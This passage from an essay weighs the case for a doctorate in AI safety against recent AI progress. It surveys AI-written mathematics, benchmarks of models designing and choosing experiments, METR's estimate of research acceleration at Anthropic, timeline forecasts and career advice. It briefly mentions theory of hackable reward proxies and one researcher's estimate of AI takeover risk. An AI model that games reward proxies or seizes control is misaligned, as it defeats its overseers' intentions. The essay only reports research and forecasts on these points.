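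The safety doctorates of the following years fit the argument fairly well. Impact measures for small grids were specialised research that came too early, but the training their inventors received kept its value. RLHF is a counterexample, since it was just as specialised when researchers developed it in 2017. Ord accepted that some early research would be worthwhile for its side effects, such as giving a subject enough academic standing to attract other researchers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had this effect two years later. One commenter added that researchers learn things from a concrete project that they can't learn from planning alone.

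The strength of the argument today depends on how far away the danger is. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, then more than 25 years away. If only five years remain, researchers can see the problem more clearly and have less reason to postpone specialised work, but they also have less time to use what they would learn from a long training.

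### Theorems

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems and produced 372 families of related results. Most results took an average of about three hours of computation. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026).

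If each family corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. A student can't tell in advance which problems those will be, and later models will presumably make progress on a larger share. A thesis that only proves conjectures other people have already stated precisely is therefore risky, since a model might prove them in an afternoon.

The theoretical work in the safety theses seldom started from a finished conjecture. Before Skalse and colleagues could prove anything about hackable proxies, they had to decide what "hackable" should mean, and other researchers later replaced their definition with a weaker one. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions capture what people are worried about. When proofs take little effort, choosing definitions becomes easier, because a student can try several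 and compare their consequences. Easier proofs do not weaken Skalse's main argument for mathematical work, which is that experiments alone cannot show a very powerful system to be safe. They may also bring his theory of outer alignment sooner than he estimated.

### Experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well AI models design experiments on a problem that somebody else has set. They wrote eight AI research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt went as follows:

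1. The model, or a human expert, described an experiment.
2. A separate AI coding agent, the same one for everybody, ran it on a single GPU and reported the result.
3. The model or expert used the result to design the next experiment, and continued until the GPU had worked for 40 hours or five days had passed.

Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much GPU time experts and models needed to reach the same score. If an expert needed 40 hours and a model 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results doubled about every 15 months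 throughout.

The tasks were easier to measure than most research, because each had a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much the results varied between repeated runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no component new to the literature, nor did they find any in the experts' submissions.

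A thesis that mainly raises the score on an existing benchmark now competes with AI agents that do such work for a small fraction of the cost. Papers that lowered the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders did this kind of work, which would be a poor choice for a thesis now even if sparse autoencoders had not disappointed. A student with their own question is better off than before, because agents can run many more experiments on it. The student can then spend more time building a measure that other people will trust and checking whether an effect is real.

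### Choosing questions

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, came closer to testing whether models can pick problems worth solving, which Jaffe and Sherburn did not test. Six models read seven recent NLP papers. For each paper, each model proposed and ranked five cheap experiments, first working alone and then as a team of copies. Other AI agents attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI models judged the results.

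The judges rated 194 experiments as sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. About 5% of all the experiments opened a new direction, while 44% matched lists of obvious follow-ups that the models had written separately. For one paper, the four stronger models all put the same check first, whether they worked alone or in teams.

The models were not much good at ranking their own ideas. Their top choice matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it did better than taking the first experiment the model had listed. The judges were AI models too, so the study cannot show how experienced researchers would have rated the ideas. Still, AI companies' behaviour also suggests that models are weak at choosing what to research. Kanke cites an earlier METR assessment of four leading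 AI developers, which found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas.

So far, AI therefore offers less competition in choosing questions than in the other two kinds of work. A student who extends each new paper in the obvious direction should expect agents to get there first. But people do not necessarily choose well, as Turner's and Chan's verdicts on their own topics suggest. A student who wants to specialise in choosing questions needs a way to find out whether their choices are good, and a thesis usually provides that evidence only after several years.

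### How much time there may be

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

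Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complex work. Jaffe and Sherburn's results have the same limitation.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The primary source is Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). By late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building newer models a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*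 (2026). His remark is more recent, but a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

An acceleration like the one METR describes would give a student reason to assume a higher stranding rate. In the illustration, doubling that rate, h, from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered the value of a single five-year result from 0.56 to 0.39. However, models can improve quickly without changing in kind. As they improved, a thesis on checking the work of a system that knows more than its users would become more relevant, while one on current models' mistakes would run out of examples.

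Forecasts of AI progress differ by more than a decade. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. In November 2026, Christiano said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. In a debate published that month on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He also saw about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI.

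The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May. Their median date for AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation was 2050, assuming this happens this century. The panel answered before METR's assessment, and the forecasts are for different events, so the dates are not directly comparable. Still, a student who graduates in 2033 would be too late on Christiano's view, but would have about seven years to work before Erdil's median date and seventeen before the panel's.

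### Whether to do it as a doctorate

Gleave, Ortega and McGowan argue in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that a doctorate is usually the best training for a *research lead*, someone who finds and judges new ideas and can supervise others. An idea may take six months to test, but an experienced mentor can often tell at once whether it is promising. A student who proposes an idea to a mentor every week therefore learns faster than someone who works alone and waits for results. Employees in industry or at non-profits often carry out other people's plans, so they get less practice at finding and judging ideas.

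Becoming a research lead typically takes about five years. Gleave and colleagues accept that this looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI sooner, but consider the case for it much stronger if transformative AI is ten years away. They also warn that a doctorate teaches students to predict whether a project will work, but does little to teach them to judge whether its outcome would matter for safety. Students have to learn that elsewhere, for example from a reading group or an internship with a safety team. AI is still weak at choosing research questions, so a research lead's skills may keep their value longer than skill at running experiments.

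*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who left a German doctorate in AI safety, argues that most academic papers have no effect on the world and that people inside AI companies hear about urgent problems long before academics do. It adds that universities have little computing power and limited access to the most advanced models, that students may wait months or years to learn whether a project has worked, and that many become unhappy. The essay also points out that the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees.

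Its author still accepts that freedom to explore builds research judgement, and that a doctorate may be the best option for someone who cannot get a job at a safety organisation or leading company. The author calls the lack of computing power a medium-sized problem, because academics can often show that an idea works on a small model, but someone with more resources then has to adopt it. The author disagrees with Gleave and colleagues about feedback, mostly over how good the adviser will be. Both essays advise applicants to question a laboratory's current students before joining.

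Lawsen, then a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, wrote in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023) that personal fit mattered much more than forecasts. Lawsen used predictions from Metaculus, where forecasters gave a 9% chance that AGI had already arrived by the site's definition, and a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, six years later. If work became worthless once AGI arrived, a six-year delay would keep 41/91, or 45%, of a career's expected value. A doctorate would then be worthwhile if it made the later work at least 2.2 times as valuable.

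Lawsen thought the true downside was smaller because doctoral students also produce research. Turner's thesis was one example, though Turner had by then come to regret its topics.

Commenters objected that the calculation treats every year before AGI as equally valuable. Early work may be worth more, because later researchers can build on it and because a small field gains more from each extra person. Lawsen replied that a doctorate replaces a researcher's least experienced years, and that people working shortly before AGI will know much better what it looks like. The second point is Ord's argument about nearsightedness. But forecasts can matter a great deal in this calculation. If only 20% of the remaining probability lay beyond graduation, the doctorate would have to make later work five times as valuable.

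Chughtai (2024), in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, recommends that people apply even if they are unsure about doing a PhD, because an application takes between a few days and a few weeks and the course starts almost a year later. A student can also leave if a better opportunity comes up or if AI advances faster than expected. Chughtai warns that leaving may upset the adviser and harm the wider safety community. For instance, an adviser who has lost one safety student might hesitate to take another.

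The option to leave is useful only if the student would take it. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* describes students who stayed when they should have quit, partly because quitting feels like failure. Its author decided before starting to reconsider the doctorate at a later point, and left when that point came. At Berkeley, a student could set such a date shortly before the qualifying examination, when they may have a paper or two to judge by and have not yet committed to a thesis plan.
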